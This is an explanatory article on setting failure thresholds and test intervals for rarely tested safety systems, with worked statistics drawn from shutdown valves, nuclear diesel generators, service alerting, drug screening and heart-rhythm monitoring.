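# Setting failure thresholds when a system is tested rarely

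## Test interval, counting window and failure threshold

Safety equipment such as standby generators, shut-off valves and fire pumps often sits idle for months and then has to work immediately, and the only way to learn whether it would work is to try it. Owners therefore test it on a schedule, record the failures, and must investigate or repair when the failures reach a set number within a set period. Regulators write rules of the same form for air and water quality, and hospitals use them for deaths after surgery. Developers of AI models face a similar choice of rule when they test a model every few months for dangerous behaviour.

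A failure threshold rule sets a number of failures and the period in which they are counted. Its effect also depends on how often the system is tested, which is often left unstated. If tests become rarer but the rule doesn't change, the alarm may become impossible to trigger, or a single chance failure may be enough to trigger it.

### Terms

A *test* is one trial that the system passes or fails; documents on nuclear power call it a demand. The *test interval*, T, is the time from one scheduled test to the next. When staff run several tests on one occasion, those tests form a *batch*, and T is the time from one batch to the next. The *counting window*, W, is the span over which the rule counts failures. It is usually a period such as 30 days, but it can also be a set number of the most recent tests, as in the rules for emergency diesel generators. The *failure threshold*, k, is the number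 of failures in the window that raises the alarm.

The *failure probability*, p, is the chance that one test fails, and the *failure rate*, λ, is the expected number of failures per unit of time. A unit that is tested daily and fails one test in twenty has p = 0.05 and λ = 0.05 per day. A *hidden failure* is a fault that stays unknown until the next test or the next time the unit is needed.

A *false alarm* is an alarm raised when the system is as good as it should be. *Power* is the chance that the alarm goes off when the system has become worse by a stated amount, and *detection delay* is the time between that decline and the alarm. A higher threshold reduces false alarms but also lowers power and lengthens the delay. How favorable this tradeoff is depends on the number of tests in the window.

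### How many failures to expect

In this example, staff test a unit once a day. The unit fails one test in 500 (p = 0.002) when it is in good order and one in 20 (p = 0.05) when it is degraded. The rule raises an alarm at two failures in 30 days. How well it works depends on the chance of two or more failures in 30 tests, which the binomial formula gives.

The University of Queensland's *Discrete Distributions*, a textbook chapter, builds the formula up from three trials. In terms of failures, the chance that the first two tests fail and the third succeeds is p × p × (1 − p). The one success could equally have come first or second, so the chance of exactly two failures in three tests is 3p²(1 − p). For the degraded unit that is 3 × 0.0025 × 0.95, or about 0.7%. With n tests, the chance of exactly x failures is

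P(x failures) = C(n, x) · pˣ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˣ

where C(n, x) is the number of ways to choose which x of the n tests fail.

Over 30 tests, the degraded unit has a 21.5% chance of no failures and a 33.9% chance of exactly one. The remaining 44.6% is the chance of two or more failures, which is the rule's power in one window. The same calculation for the healthy unit gives a false-alarm probability of 0.17%, or about one month in 600.

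Sometimes there are no separate trials to count, only failures scattered over time: a pump that runs continuously and trips now and then. Here the Poisson formula serves. If the expected number of failures in the window is m = λW, then

P(x failures) = e⁻ᵐ · mˣ / x!

where e is about 2.718 and x! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to x (with 0! = 1). At a rate of 0.05 per day, a 30-day window has m = 1.5. The chance of no failure is 22.3%, of one 33.5%, and of two or more 44.2%, close to the binomial answer. The two formulas agree whenever the tests are many and p is small.

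Both make assumptions that real equipment may not meet. For the binomial, the *Reliability & Life Testing Handbook, Volume 2* requires that every trial end in success or failure, that the probability stay the same from trial to trial, and that no outcome affect another. A unit that wears out between tests violates the second condition. Thirty tests in one afternoon, all with the same cold oil, may violate the third.

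The average delay before an alarm is a separate quantity from the chance of an alarm in one window. In practice, the 30-day window rolls forward and staff check the count daily. A degraded unit first fails after 20 days on average. There is a 77% chance that the second failure comes soon enough to fall in the same window; otherwise, the count restarts from the later failure. On average, the alarm comes 46 days after degradation begins. For a healthy unit, the same calculation gives one false alarm in about 26 years.

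### When the window is shorter than the interval

Now suppose the owner switches from daily to quarterly tests, 91 days apart, but keeps the same rule. No 30-day window can then contain two tests, so none can contain two failures. Even a broken unit that fails every test for ten years would never set off the alarm.

The same argument gives a condition for any threshold. The first and last of k consecutive tests lie (k − 1)T apart, so a rule of k failures can fire only if

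W > (k − 1)T

With quarterly tests, a threshold of two needs a window longer than 91 days and a threshold of three a window longer than 182.

If the owner lowers the threshold to one, the rule can fire again, and each test raises the alarm with probability p. For the healthy unit, p is 0.2%, the same figure as before, but for the degraded unit it is 5%, down from 45%. The degraded unit's first failure takes 1/p = 20 tests on average, or five years, and there is a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) that it passes all of the first 20 tests.

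The table compares several rules for the same unit. The waits are averages that assume p jumps from 0.002 to 0.05 and stays there.

| Tests | Alarm at | Wait if degraded | Wait for a false alarm if healthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily | 2 failures in 30 days | 46 days | 26 years |
| Quarterly | 2 failures in 30 days | never | never |
| Quarterly | 1 failure | 5 years | 125 years |
| Quarterly | 2 failures in 100 days | 105 years | over 60,000 years |
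| Quarterly | 2 failures in the last 30 tests | 11.5 years | 2,300 years |
| Quarterly batch of 30 | 2 failures in the batch | 7 months | 149 years |

The rule in the fourth row can trigger, because it meets the condition W > (k − 1)T, but it has almost no power. A 100-day window holds at most two quarterly tests, so both have to fail.

An alarm after one failure is also weaker evidence of a fault. Suppose one unit in a hundred is degraded. A degraded unit is 25 times as likely as a healthy one to fail a quarterly test, but healthy units are 99 times as common, so about four alarms in five come from healthy units. Under the original daily rule, about 73% of the alarms in a given window would be genuine. Software engineers call this share precision. Google's *Alerting on SLOs*, a guide to alarms for online services, describes how precision drops sharply when there are few events to count.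 (An SLO, or service level objective, is a target such as 99.9% of requests answered properly.) If a service receives ten requests an hour, one failure makes its hourly error rate 10%. At a 99.9% target, that failure uses up 13.9% of the failures allowed for the whole month, and the alarm summons an engineer immediately, although single requests fail for many temporary and unimportant reasons.

Software alerts can also be impossible to trigger. Google gives the example of a service with a target of only 90% and an alert that fires when one hour uses 2% of the month's allowed failures. An hour is 1/720 of a 30-day month, and a tenth of all requests are allowed to fail, so even a total outage uses only 1.4% of the allowance in that hour. The cause is a threshold too high for its window, not rare testing, but calculating the worst possible result in the window and comparing it with the threshold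 would have caught this problem too.

Prometheus, a widely used monitoring program, has a closer parallel. It takes a reading from each machine at a fixed interval and calculates how fast a quantity is rising over a window that the user chooses. The calculation needs at least two readings. Robust Perception's advice to users, *what range should i use with rate*, recommends a window at least four times the interval between readings. With a reading every 10 seconds, a 10-second window would be enough in principle. A reading may still be arriving when the calculation runs, which raises the safe window to 20 seconds and then to about 30, and allowing for one failed reading raises it to 40. Owners of physical equipment need a similar margin. If one quarterly test may be missed, a two-failure rule needs a window longer than 182 days, because the two nearest results could be that far apart.

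### When an inspection sees only recent records

The problem also arises when equipment records its own faults but keeps the record only briefly. Suppose a machine logs every fault and erases each entry after seven days, and an inspector reads the log every 28 days. Here W is how long the log keeps an entry, and T is the time between readings. The inspector sees a momentary fault only if it occurs in the seven days before a reading, and so sees a quarter of such faults.

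Longer episodes are easier to catch. An episode of length d leaves a trace if any part of it falls within the seven days before a reading. Its start can therefore lie anywhere from W + d before the reading up to the reading itself, a stretch of length W + d in each cycle of length T. If episodes start at random moments,

chance that the log shows some part of an episode = (W + d)/T, at most 1

The inspector has a 10/28, or 36%, chance of seeing part of a three-day episode. An episode must last at least 21 days for the inspector to be certain of seeing part of it.

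A short log can reduce the chance of reaching a failure threshold by more than it reduces coverage. If momentary faults arrive at 0.05 per day, a complete 28-day record would hold 1.4 on average, and two or more 41% of the time. The seven-day log would hold 0.35 on average, and two or more 5% of the time. It covers a quarter of the period, but the chance of reaching a threshold of two falls to about an eighth of what it would be with the complete record.

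Health surveys have this structure. *Estimating the Effect of Recurrent Infectious Diseases on Nutritional Status* simulates visits at various intervals. At each visit, an interviewer asks on which of the previous seven days the person was ill. To allow for forgetting, the model assumes that people always report an illness present two days before the visit but report earlier illness less and less reliably, which makes the effective window shorter than seven days.

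Drug screening is a harsher case, because a urine test detects use only over the last day or few days. The study *simulation drug use and urine screening patterns* assumed detection windows of 24, 48 and 72 hours. With eight tests a year, the chance of a positive result in a given month was only slightly above 50%, even for daily users, because eight tests scattered at random over a year miss any given month about half the time. *Random drug tests at work* reports calculations for a testing rate of 50%, meaning half as many tests a year as there are employees. Such a programme identifies 40% of daily users in a year, close to the share of employees whom a random draw would pick at least once, about 39%. Coverage drops quickly when drug use is less frequent, to 8% of monthly users and 1% of annual users.

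### Persistent and intermittent failures

The harm from a long test interval depends on whether the fault is still present when the test comes. A persistent hidden failure, such as a seized valve, remains until someone finds it. If the test is good, the next one will detect the failure, so the delay is at most T and averages T/2, or about a month and a half with quarterly tests. A threshold of one suits this kind of failure well. An intermittent failure comes and goes, so a test may miss it. The degraded unit with p = 0.05 behaves this way, passing 19 tests out of 20 on average even though something is always wrong with it.

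*Optimal Periodic Testing of Intermittent Faults In Embedded Pipelined Processor Applications* (Kranitis, Merentitis and colleagues, 2006) calculates the best test interval for a small processor with intermittent faults. These faults recur in bursts at the same place, whereas permanent faults reflect irreversible physical change, and transient faults appear briefly in different places because of radiation or electrical noise. The modeled processor switches at random between a working and a faulty state. A self-test takes 0.3 milliseconds and always detects a fault that is active at that moment. Testing takes time even when nothing is wrong, but an undetected fault wastes the work of a whole job, which lasts 1,000 milliseconds. The best interval minimizes the sum of these losses.

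The test interval came to 7.64 milliseconds for a permanent fault. It fell to 5.38 when the faulty spells lasted 100 milliseconds on average, and to 2.24 when they lasted 10, which raises the number of tests per job from 130 for a permanent fault to 446. The faults that are hardest to catch therefore need the most frequent testing. In the model, a fault with working spells of 100 milliseconds and faulty spells of 10 is active one-eleventh of the time. If tests are far apart, each has a 9% chance of finding the fault, and the owner should expect to need eleven tests to get a failure. Waiting is also risky because, as Kranitis and colleagues note, intermittent faults may come before permanent ones.

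Cardiologists have measured the same effect in patients. Atrial fibrillation is an irregular heart rhythm that often comes in episodes. After treatment, doctors check for its return a few times a year, using recordings that last from a day to a month. Some patients have an implant that records their heart rhythm continuously, so researchers can determine what occasional recordings would have missed. The review *Detection of occult atrial fibrillation in patients with embolic stroke* describes one such comparison in 574 patients known to have the condition. One 24-hour recording a year would have detected it in 31% of them, four a year in 54%, and twelve a year in 71%.

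Charitos, Ziegler and colleagues (2014), in *How Often Should We Monitor for Reliable Detection of Atrial Fibrillation Recurrence?*, used the continuous records of 647 patients to simulate more than 100,000 sets of recordings for each monitoring scheme. They found that the chance of detecting fibrillation depended on how clustered it was as well as on its total duration. Two of their patients each spent a fifth of the year in fibrillation. The first had episodes on almost every day, and a single random 24-hour recording detected fibrillation with probability 0.9. The second had most of the fibrillation within about two months, and the probability was 0.23. The look-back formula gives nearly the same result for the second patient. If the fibrillation is treated as one unbroken 73-day episode in a 364-day year, a one-day window detects it with probability (73 + 1)/364, or 0.20.

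The study also compared monitoring schedules. Twelve 24-hour recordings a year detected the condition with at least 95% probability in 83% of the patients. Three 30-day recordings did so in only 68%, although they took 90 days of monitoring against 12. The look-back formula shows why. With n windows of length W spread evenly over a year, the chance of touching an episode of length d is n(W + d)/365, provided that the episode is too short to touch two windows. Here nW is the total time monitored, while nd grows with the number of windows and matters more the longer the episode lasts. An episode of ten days has a 36% chance of touching one of the twelve short windows and a 33% chance of touching one of the three long ones, but the long windows are much more likely to catch an episode of one day. Many short recordings are therefore better for failures that last a while, as fibrillation in clusters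 does. The simulation also assumed that patients wore the recorder throughout, which probably favours the long recordings, because other studies found that many patients do not.

### What a clean record proves

Rare tests also make it hard to show that a system is reliable. If the true failure probability is p, the chance of n independent tests without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. After n tests without a failure, the upper 95% confidence bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5%. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) ≈ −3.00. Since ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, the bound is about 3/n, a result known as the *rule of three*.

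In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons to use the rule of three when many were reporting series of keyhole operations without a single death or complication. They took the rule from a 1983 paper by the Canadian statistician Hanley, *If nothing goes wrong, is everything all right?*, and recommend it for n above 30. For smaller n it gives too high a bound, and the exact bound, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), is easy to calculate.

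If the unit with quarterly tests passes all four in a year, the exact upper bound on its failure probability is 53%, so the record is compatible with a unit that fails half its tests. Ruling out p = 0.05 at this level of confidence takes 59 clean tests, which is two months of daily testing or nearly 15 years of quarterly testing. Showing that the unit is as good as the healthy value, 0.002, takes about 1,500 clean tests.

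*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that an upper 95% bound, chosen out of caution, can backfire when someone uses it in a further prediction or decision. It recommends starting from all the available information and considering the full range of uncertainty. If experience shows that 99 in 100 units like the quarterly one are healthy and one is degraded, then four clean tests lower the chance that this unit is degraded from 1% to 0.8%, and its expected failure probability is about 0.0024. An owner who planned on the bound of 53% would replace a unit that is almost certainly sound. This objection applies only where such experience exists. For a new kind of system, nobody knows what share is degraded, and the bound has the advantage of not requiring a guess.

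### Ways out

Engineers, regulators and statisticians have tried several changes to the rule or to the tests:

- a longer window, which holds at least k tests;
- a window that counts tests instead of days;
- batches of tests on each occasion;
- pooled results from similar units;
- escalation, where one failure leads to more, or more frequent, tests, as in the sampling of drinking water;
- a running score, which rises after a failure and falls after a success and has no fixed window, as some surgeons use.

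A longer window and a count by tests make the threshold reachable but add no tests, so reaching it can still take a long time. In the table, a threshold of two failures in the last 30 quarterly tests takes more than a decade to reach. A long window also keeps the alarm on after the fault is fixed. In one of Google's examples, a 36-hour window detects a complete outage in about two minutes, but the alarm continues for 36 hours after the repair.

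Batches add tests, and in the table they shorten the wait from years to months. They help only to the extent that the tests resemble real use. Google suggests artificial requests for services with few users but warns that these can cover only a small part of what real users do. If a fault affects real users but not the artificial requests, the many artificial successes hide it.

Pooling has a similar weakness. If 25 of the units above are each tested quarterly and all degrade together, the expected number of failures per quarter rises from 0.05 to 1.25, and somebody will notice within months. If only one unit degrades, the number rises to 0.098, and it would take years of pooled counts to distinguish that increase from chance. Google therefore advises combining services that share a cause of failure, such as a common database, and keeping a separate, slower alarm for each service.

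## Shutdown valves in process plants: choosing the test interval

An emergency shutdown valve on a gas line may stand open for years, closing only when a sensor detects dangerous pressure and a controller sends the signal. If the stem seizes in the meantime, gas keeps flowing as normal and nobody has a reason to check the valve. A seized valve is a persistent fault, for which a threshold of one failure works well, so the owner's main decision is how often to test.

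Two international standards guide the choice of test interval. IEC 61508 covers electronic safety systems in general, and IEC 61511 adapts it to process plants such as refineries. Both treat the sensor, controller and valve as a single safety function. A *proof test* is a periodic test meant to reveal hidden dangerous faults so that the crew can repair them. Proof-testing a valve usually means closing it fully and checking that it closes in time.

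Some faults can be found without a proof test. *Reliability Prediction Method for Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Lundteigen and colleagues, 2009), a handbook from the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, describes electronic self-tests that detect a lost signal or an out-of-range reading. Operators sometimes notice a stuck valve while isolating equipment for maintenance. An emergency also reveals the fault, but too late. An ordinary plant shutdown can replace a proof test if the records show which valves closed and how fast, although it may leave parts of the safety function untested.

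### How long a fault stays hidden

Here λ is the rate of dangerous hidden failures only. We assume for now that λ is constant, that every test finds any fault, and that repair is immediate. A fault that persists until the next test is equally likely to arise at any moment between two tests, so it stays hidden for T/2 hours on average. Multiplying this by λ faults per hour gives the fraction of time the valve is broken, λT/2.

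The same result follows from the chance that the valve is broken at a time t after the last test. This chance is 1 − e^(−λt), which is close to λt when λt is small. Its average over the interval is

PFD = (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ λt dt = λT/2

PFD is the average *probability of failure on demand*, the chance that the valve is broken when an emergency occurs at a random moment. With λ = 0.000001 per hour, or one failure in 114 years, and yearly tests (T = 8,760 hours), the PFD is 0.0044, so the valve would be stuck in about one emergency in 230.

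Repair time adds little to the average outage. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508-6* (2024) gives the standard's simplified formulas, which add the mean repair time to half the test interval, T/2. With annual testing, an eight-hour repair lengthens the average outage from 4,380 hours to 4,388. American nuclear regulators have used the same T/2 in a performance indicator, where a single failure could set off an alarm.

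The standards define four safety integrity levels (SILs), each with a range for the PFD:

| Level | Average PFD |
|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 |

A PFD of 0.0044 falls within SIL 2, which has an upper limit of 0.01. That limit applies to the whole function, so the valve alone uses 44% of it, and the sensor and controller must share the rest. To bring this valve below 0.001, the upper limit of SIL 3, the owner would have to test it more often than every 2,000 hours (about 12 weeks).

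The PFD is an average, but the probability of failure rises between tests. Hauge and colleagues point out that a system can therefore meet its target on average and still exceed it just before a test. If the owner tests the valve every two years, the average is 0.0087, still within SIL 2, but the probability passes 0.01 after about 14 months and reaches 0.017 just before the next test. The average is the right measure if emergencies come at random, but it is too optimistic if they tend to come late in the interval, for example because the rest of the plant also deteriorates between overhauls.

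A second valve in the same line reduces risk less than it would if the valves failed independently, because some faults disable both. With independent failures and both valves tested on the same day, the chance that both were broken would average (λT)²/3, or 0.00003. If one fault in twenty has a cause that disables both valves, such as sand in the gas, these shared faults alone contribute 0.05 × λT/2 = 0.0002, about eight times as much.

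### The best interval when testing has a cost

Tests take the system out of service and may wear it out early, according to *Nuclear plant reliability analysis*, a report on standby systems. The formula λT/2 omits both effects, so on its own it implies that the owner should test as often as possible.

Suppose that each test makes the valve unavailable for τ hours. The fraction of time lost to testing is then about τ/T, and the total unavailability is

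U(T) = λT/2 + τ/T

The first term grows with the interval and the second shrinks. Setting the derivative, λ/2 − τ/T², equal to zero gives

T = √(2τ/λ)

For τ = 2 hours and λ = 0.000001 per hour, the best interval is √4,000,000 = 2,000 hours. The two terms are then equal, at 0.001 each.

| Time between tests | Broken without anyone knowing | Out of service for testing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 0.0001 | 0.0119 | 0.0120 |
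| 1 month | 0.0004 | 0.0027 | 0.0031 |
| 2,000 hours | 0.0010 | 0.0010 | 0.0020 |
| 6 months | 0.0022 | 0.0005 | 0.0026 |
| 1 year | 0.0044 | 0.0002 | 0.0046 |
| 2 years | 0.0088 | 0.0001 | 0.0089 |

Weekly testing gives this valve a higher unavailability than testing every two years, but near the optimum the exact interval matters little. Testing at x times the best interval multiplies the minimum unavailability by (x + 1/x)/2, so half or twice the best interval raises unavailability by only 25%. Tables published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) list optimum intervals and the ranges that keep unavailability within 10%, 20% or 30% of its minimum. For this valve, the formula gives a range of about 1,280 to 3,120 hours for the 10% limit. This tolerance helps because owners rarely know the failure rate λ accurately. If the true rate is four times the estimate, the chosen interval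 is twice the best one, and unavailability is 25% above its minimum.

The term τ/T assumes that the plant keeps running while the valve is out of service. Hauge and colleagues treat this planned downtime separately, because operators often test during a scheduled shutdown or take other precautions. During a complete shutdown, the valve has nothing to protect against, so the term is zero. The owner still pays for labor and lost production, so the remaining cost of testing is financial.

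Barlow, Hunter and Proschan gave the standard solution in *Optimum Checking Procedures* (1963). In their model each check costs c₁, and every hour between a failure and its discovery costs c₂. If the failure rate is constant, the best schedule has equal intervals, whose length satisfies

e^(λT) − λT = 1 + λc₁/c₂

When λT is small, this reduces to T = √(2c₁/(λc₂)), the earlier formula with c₁/c₂ in place of τ. Suppose a test costs $10,000, the valve is needed once in ten years, and a failure then would cause $50 million of damage. An hour with a broken valve costs an average of $50 million × 1/87,600, or about $570. This makes c₁/c₂ 17.5 hours and the best interval about 5,900 hours, or eight months. In *A Note on Optimal Inspection Intervals*, Vaurio (1994) developed approximate solutions to a cost problem of this kind and noted that they also apply to the availability of standby equipment.

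Equal intervals are optimal under a constant failure rate because a valve that has just passed a test is as good as new. If the failure rate rises with age, tests should become more frequent. *Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure* simplifies this case by treating checks as a continuous density, n(t) checks per unit of time. If the loss is proportional to the time a failure stays hidden, the best interval at age t is √(2c₁/(c₂h(t))), where h(t) is the failure rate at that age. A valve whose failure rate has quadrupled therefore needs tests twice as often. When early defects make new equipment less reliable, tests should instead become less frequent with age. For example, the Norwegian well standard NORSOK D-010 sets three monthly tests for safety valves inside oil wells, then three quarterly ones, and then six-month intervals if no test fails.

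### Tests that miss faults

A valve can close smoothly in a test and still fail to close against full pipeline pressure because its actuator is too weak. Hauge and colleagues give this example and another in which a gas detector passes its test even though its main openings are blocked, because the tester feeds gas in through a special port.

HSE's *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry*, guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator, explains why owners run incomplete tests. A test would destroy some components, such as canisters of explosion-suppressing powder. Testing others would require a shutdown or expose workers to pressure or toxic material. Some kinds of failure cannot be tested for directly, and some test methods are inadequate.

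*Proof-test coverage*, c, is the fraction of dangerous hidden faults that the test can find. The remaining faults stay until an emergency or until the owner replaces or fully overhauls the equipment, after a time L. Yokogawa's *Effects on PFDavg* (2021), a paper from a maker of control systems, gives the formula for a single component:

PFD = cλT/2 + (1 − c)λL/2

With yearly tests, 90% coverage and a 20-year life, the first term is 0.0039 and the second is 0.0088. The total of 0.0127 moves the valve from SIL 2 down to SIL 1, and more than two-thirds of that total comes from the 10% of faults that the test misses. Testing every six months would lower the total only to 0.0107, while raising coverage to 99% with yearly tests would lower it to 0.0052. An owner with a poor test should therefore improve it before testing more often. Low coverage also makes the best interval, √(2τ/(cλ)), slightly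 longer, because each test finds fewer faults for the same downtime.

In the coverage formula, undetectable faults accumulate with age, which suits slow wear that the test can't reveal. Hauge and colleagues instead add a fixed probability for "test-independent failures", which suits a design or programming error present from the first day. The choice matters because an overhaul fixes wear but not a programming error.

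Incomplete tests can still be worthwhile if they are cheap. In a partial stroke test, the valve moves a short way and returns, so the plant can keep running. Suppose this test finds 60% of dangerous faults and the owner does it monthly, in addition to a complete yearly test. The PFD is then 0.6 × λ × 730/2 + 0.4 × λ × 8,760/2, or about 0.0020, less than half the figure for yearly tests alone.

### Tests that cause faults

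Crews can also cause failures when they test equipment. MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes list failures caused by the test itself, defects that lead to later failures, equipment disconnected or reconnected incorrectly, and tests of the wrong component. McWilliams and Martz included four types of human error in a model of the best test interval for standby safety systems (*Human Error Considerations and Annunciator Effects in Determining Optimal Test Intervals*).

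Such errors are not always a reason to test less often. If a crew leaves the valve disabled after a fraction q of tests, and the next test reveals the mistake, the valve is disabled for about a fraction q of the time, whatever the interval. At q = 0.001, that adds about 0.001 to the PFD whether the valve is tested weekly or yearly. The remedy is a better procedure, such as an independent check that the crew has reconnected everything.

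Ordinary wear behaves in a similar way. If testing adds b/T to the failure rate, it adds b/2 to λT/2 at any interval, because more frequent tests cause more faults but also reveal them sooner. Frequent testing raises the PFD through wear only if damage grows faster than the number of tests, or if repairs keep the valve out of service for long. This is more likely with diesel generators, since starting a large engine strains it more than closing a valve strains the valve. Some nuclear rules required owners to test these generators more often after failures.

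Tests may also trip the whole plant. A separate NRC report on the adverse effects of surveillance testing measures the risk from such trips alongside the risk from wear. Unlike the harm from a disabled valve, the harm from trips grows in proportion to the number of tests, so it belongs with the τ/T term and lengthens the best interval.

### How observed failures change the interval

All these calculations start from an assumed failure rate, which experience may contradict. Hauge and Lundteigen (2008), in *Guidelines for follow-up of Safety Instrumented Systems (SIS) in the operating phase*, proposed a rule for Norwegian oil and gas installations. The owner divides the number of dangerous hidden failures in a group of similar units by the group's total hours in service. This gives an observed rate, for which the owner also calculates a 90% confidence interval. Then:

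- if the observed rate is less than half the design rate and the whole confidence interval lies below the design rate, the owner may consider doubling the test interval;
- if the observed rate is more than twice the design rate and the whole confidence interval lies above it, the owner must halve the test interval.

In one example, an owner has 800 smoke detectors with a design rate of 0.8 failures per million hours. At that rate, the owner should expect 11 failures in two years but finds two. The observed rate is 0.14 per million hours, with a confidence interval from 0.025 to 0.45, so the owner may consider doubling the test interval.

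Evidence from small groups of valves is often inconclusive. Hauge and Lundteigen also consider 35 blowdown valves, which release gas in an emergency, with a design rate of 2.9 failures per million hours and one failure in three years. The observed rate is 1.1 per million hours, but the confidence interval extends to 5.2, which rules out doubling the test interval. For such cases they offer a second method, which combines the observations with the design estimate. By default, the design estimate counts as one failure in the average time between failures that it implies, here about 350,000 hours. Adding the observed failure in 920,000 hours gives two failures in 1.27 million hours, or 1.6 per million. The owner then multiplies the old test interval by the ratio of the design rate to the new estimate, which turns 12 months into 22. This is rounded towards the old interval on a fixed scale, giving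 18 months. No interval may exceed 36 months, the longest time between scheduled shutdowns on the Norwegian shelf.

The Norwegian method keeps the PFD at its original level, so T can double if λ falls by half. The square-root formula instead minimizes total unavailability, so T doubles only if λ falls to a quarter of its original value. An owner who follows the Norwegian method therefore uses good experience to test less often rather than to make the plant safer.

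Hauge and Lundteigen warn against relying on the numbers alone. The owner should first ask whether staff recorded every failure, whether the tests could have found them all, and whether a valve might reach the end of its life before a later test. If several units fail for the same reason, such as a repeated calibration error, the owner should find and correct the root cause instead of testing more often.

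SINTEF has since revised the guideline twice, in 2021 and 2023. The 2023 edition, *Guideline for follow-up of Safety Instrumented Systems (SIS) in the operating phase*, covers how to update failure rates and optimize test intervals. *New method for updating failure rates and proof test intervals* (2020), a conference paper from SINTEF and the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, describes two ways to reassess an interval. The owner can compare the observed failure rate with the design rate, as before, or the observed PFD with the PFD allowed for that type of equipment. The second comparison makes more sense where the original interval was shorter than necessary, since a failure rate above the design value may then still be acceptable.

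### A fleet of 100 valves

Suppose a company has 100 of the valves described earlier, with λ = 0.000001 per hour, and tests each once a year. Together they accumulate 876,000 hours a year, so the company should expect 0.88 failures a year. The Poisson formula gives a 42% chance of no failures in a year, 36% of one, 16% of two and 6% of three or more. A manager who took three or more failures in a year as proof of deterioration would be wrong about once every 17 years.

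Three failures in the first year also fall just short of the Norwegian rule for halving the test interval. The observed rate is 3.4 per million hours, but the confidence interval starts at 0.93, slightly below the design rate of 1. Under the second method, the company would shorten the test interval from 12 months to nine. Four failures would require halving under the first rule, and a healthy fleet has a 1.2% chance of four or more in its first year. But the company repeats the calculation as the record grows, and with yearly checks the chance of at least one false alarm in the first five years is about 7%.

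The rule also has limited statistical power. If every valve fails at three times the design rate from the start, the chance of four or more failures in the first year is only 27%.

A greater weakness is that Hauge and Lundteigen tell owners to use the whole record since the start of operation, unless they have replaced or redesigned the equipment, so the counting window keeps growing. Suppose the fleet performs as designed for ten years, with about nine failures, and its failure rate then triples. The cumulative rate would take another ten years, on average, to reach twice the design rate. The 2020 method adds what its abstract calls periodisation to the estimate, which should help if it separates recent experience from old.

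Testing these valves more often would add little evidence about them. Because the faults persist, the fleet has about 0.88 failures a year whether the company tests monthly or yearly. Monthly tests find each fault sooner, but the amount of evidence about λ depends on valve-hours.

### Can pooling hide one bad valve?

Pooling assumes that the valves are alike. Suppose that 99 of the 100 are healthy and one, installed where the gas carries sand, has a failure rate 100 times higher. It fails 58% of its yearly tests and is broken a third of the time, so the equipment behind it has very little protection. Yet the average PFD of the fleet is 0.0077, still within SIL 2, and the fleet has only a 4% chance of reaching four failures in the first year.

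Pooling helps because a single valve provides almost no evidence. For a valve without failures, Hauge and Lundteigen allow the owner to double the test interval only if the upper end of a one-sided 90% confidence interval for the failure rate is below the design rate. That takes 2.3 million failure-free hours, which is 263 years for one valve but less than three for the fleet. When the rule for halving the interval is applied to one valve, a single failure in the first five yearly tests is enough to trigger it.

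One answer to the objection is to pool only valves that work under similar conditions. *PDS Data Handbook* (Ottermo, Hauge and Håbrekke, 2021), a collection of failure data for safety equipment, gives separate rates for some equipment according to attributes such as size and the process it serves. But smaller groups bring back the shortage of evidence. If the company divides its fleet into five groups of 20, each group needs 13 years without a failure before the company may double that group's test interval. Companies can offset this by sharing data. *APOS 2.0* (Lundteigen and Håbrekke, 2026) describes a Norwegian project that is updating the handbook and developing common formats for exchanging failure data between companies.

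The company can also keep a separate count for each valve, as Google advises for online services. A rule that raises an alarm when the same valve fails two of its last three yearly tests would have a 62% chance of catching the bad valve in its first three tests, assuming that repairs don't remove the cause of its failures. The chance that at least one of 100 healthy valves would trigger the alarm in three years is about 2%. The company can then use the pooled count to set the test interval for the fleet and the individual counts to find a valve that fails more often than the rest.

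## Emergency diesel generators: counting failures by tests, not by months

When a nuclear plant loses its connection to the grid, large diesel generators supply the electricity it still needs to cool the reactor. Each has to start promptly, reach full speed and power one large motor after another. The NRC's *Application and Testing of Onsite Emergency Alternating Current Power Sources* (2021) notes that such a motor draws five to eight times its normal current as it starts, and that the generator may have to run for up to 30 days. If the generators also fail, the plant has no alternating current. This is called a station blackout, and it can lead to a core melt.

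In the 1970s, the NRC's goal was for generators at new plants to start 99% of the time. Generators at operating plants started only about 94% of the time, according to *Item B-56*, the NRC's summary of how it handled the problem. If a reactor has two generators, needs only one, and their failures are independent, the chance that neither starts is 0.01% at the goal and 0.36% at the actual average. The agency later settled on lower targets, 95% for some plants and 97.5% for others, depending on their emergency power systems.

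A rule that counted generator failures by the month would raise more false alarms at plants that run more tests. Suppose every generator fails one test in 20, which just meets the 0.95 target, and the rule raises an alarm at three failures in ten months. Two generators tested monthly undergo 20 tests in that time, and the false-alarm probability is 7.5%. Four generators undergo 40 tests, and the probability is 32%. If the plant tests two generators every three days, as one NRC schedule required after repeated failures, it runs about 200 tests and should expect ten failures, so a false alarm is almost certain. Counting failures over a fixed number of tests avoids this problem.

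### The last 20, 50 and 100 tests

The Nuclear Management and Resources Council (NUMARC, 1989), an American industry body, set out such a rule in Appendix D of its guideline NUMARC 87-00. After each failure, the owner adds up the failures of all the generators that serve one reactor over their last 20, 50 and 100 tests, and compares the three totals with three thresholds, called triggers.

The table gives the triggers and the time each window covers for a reactor with two generators tested monthly. The percentages are binomial probabilities of reaching the 0.95 trigger in a single window.

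| Window | Time covered | Trigger, 0.95 target | Chance if p = 0.05 | Chance if p = 0.10 | Trigger, 0.975 target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 tests | 10 months | 3 failures | 7.5% | 32% | 3 failures |
| 50 tests | 25 months | 5 failures | 10% | 57% | 4 failures |
| 100 tests | 50 months | 8 failures | 13% | 79% | 5 failures |

The longer windows have much more power for a small increase in false alarms.

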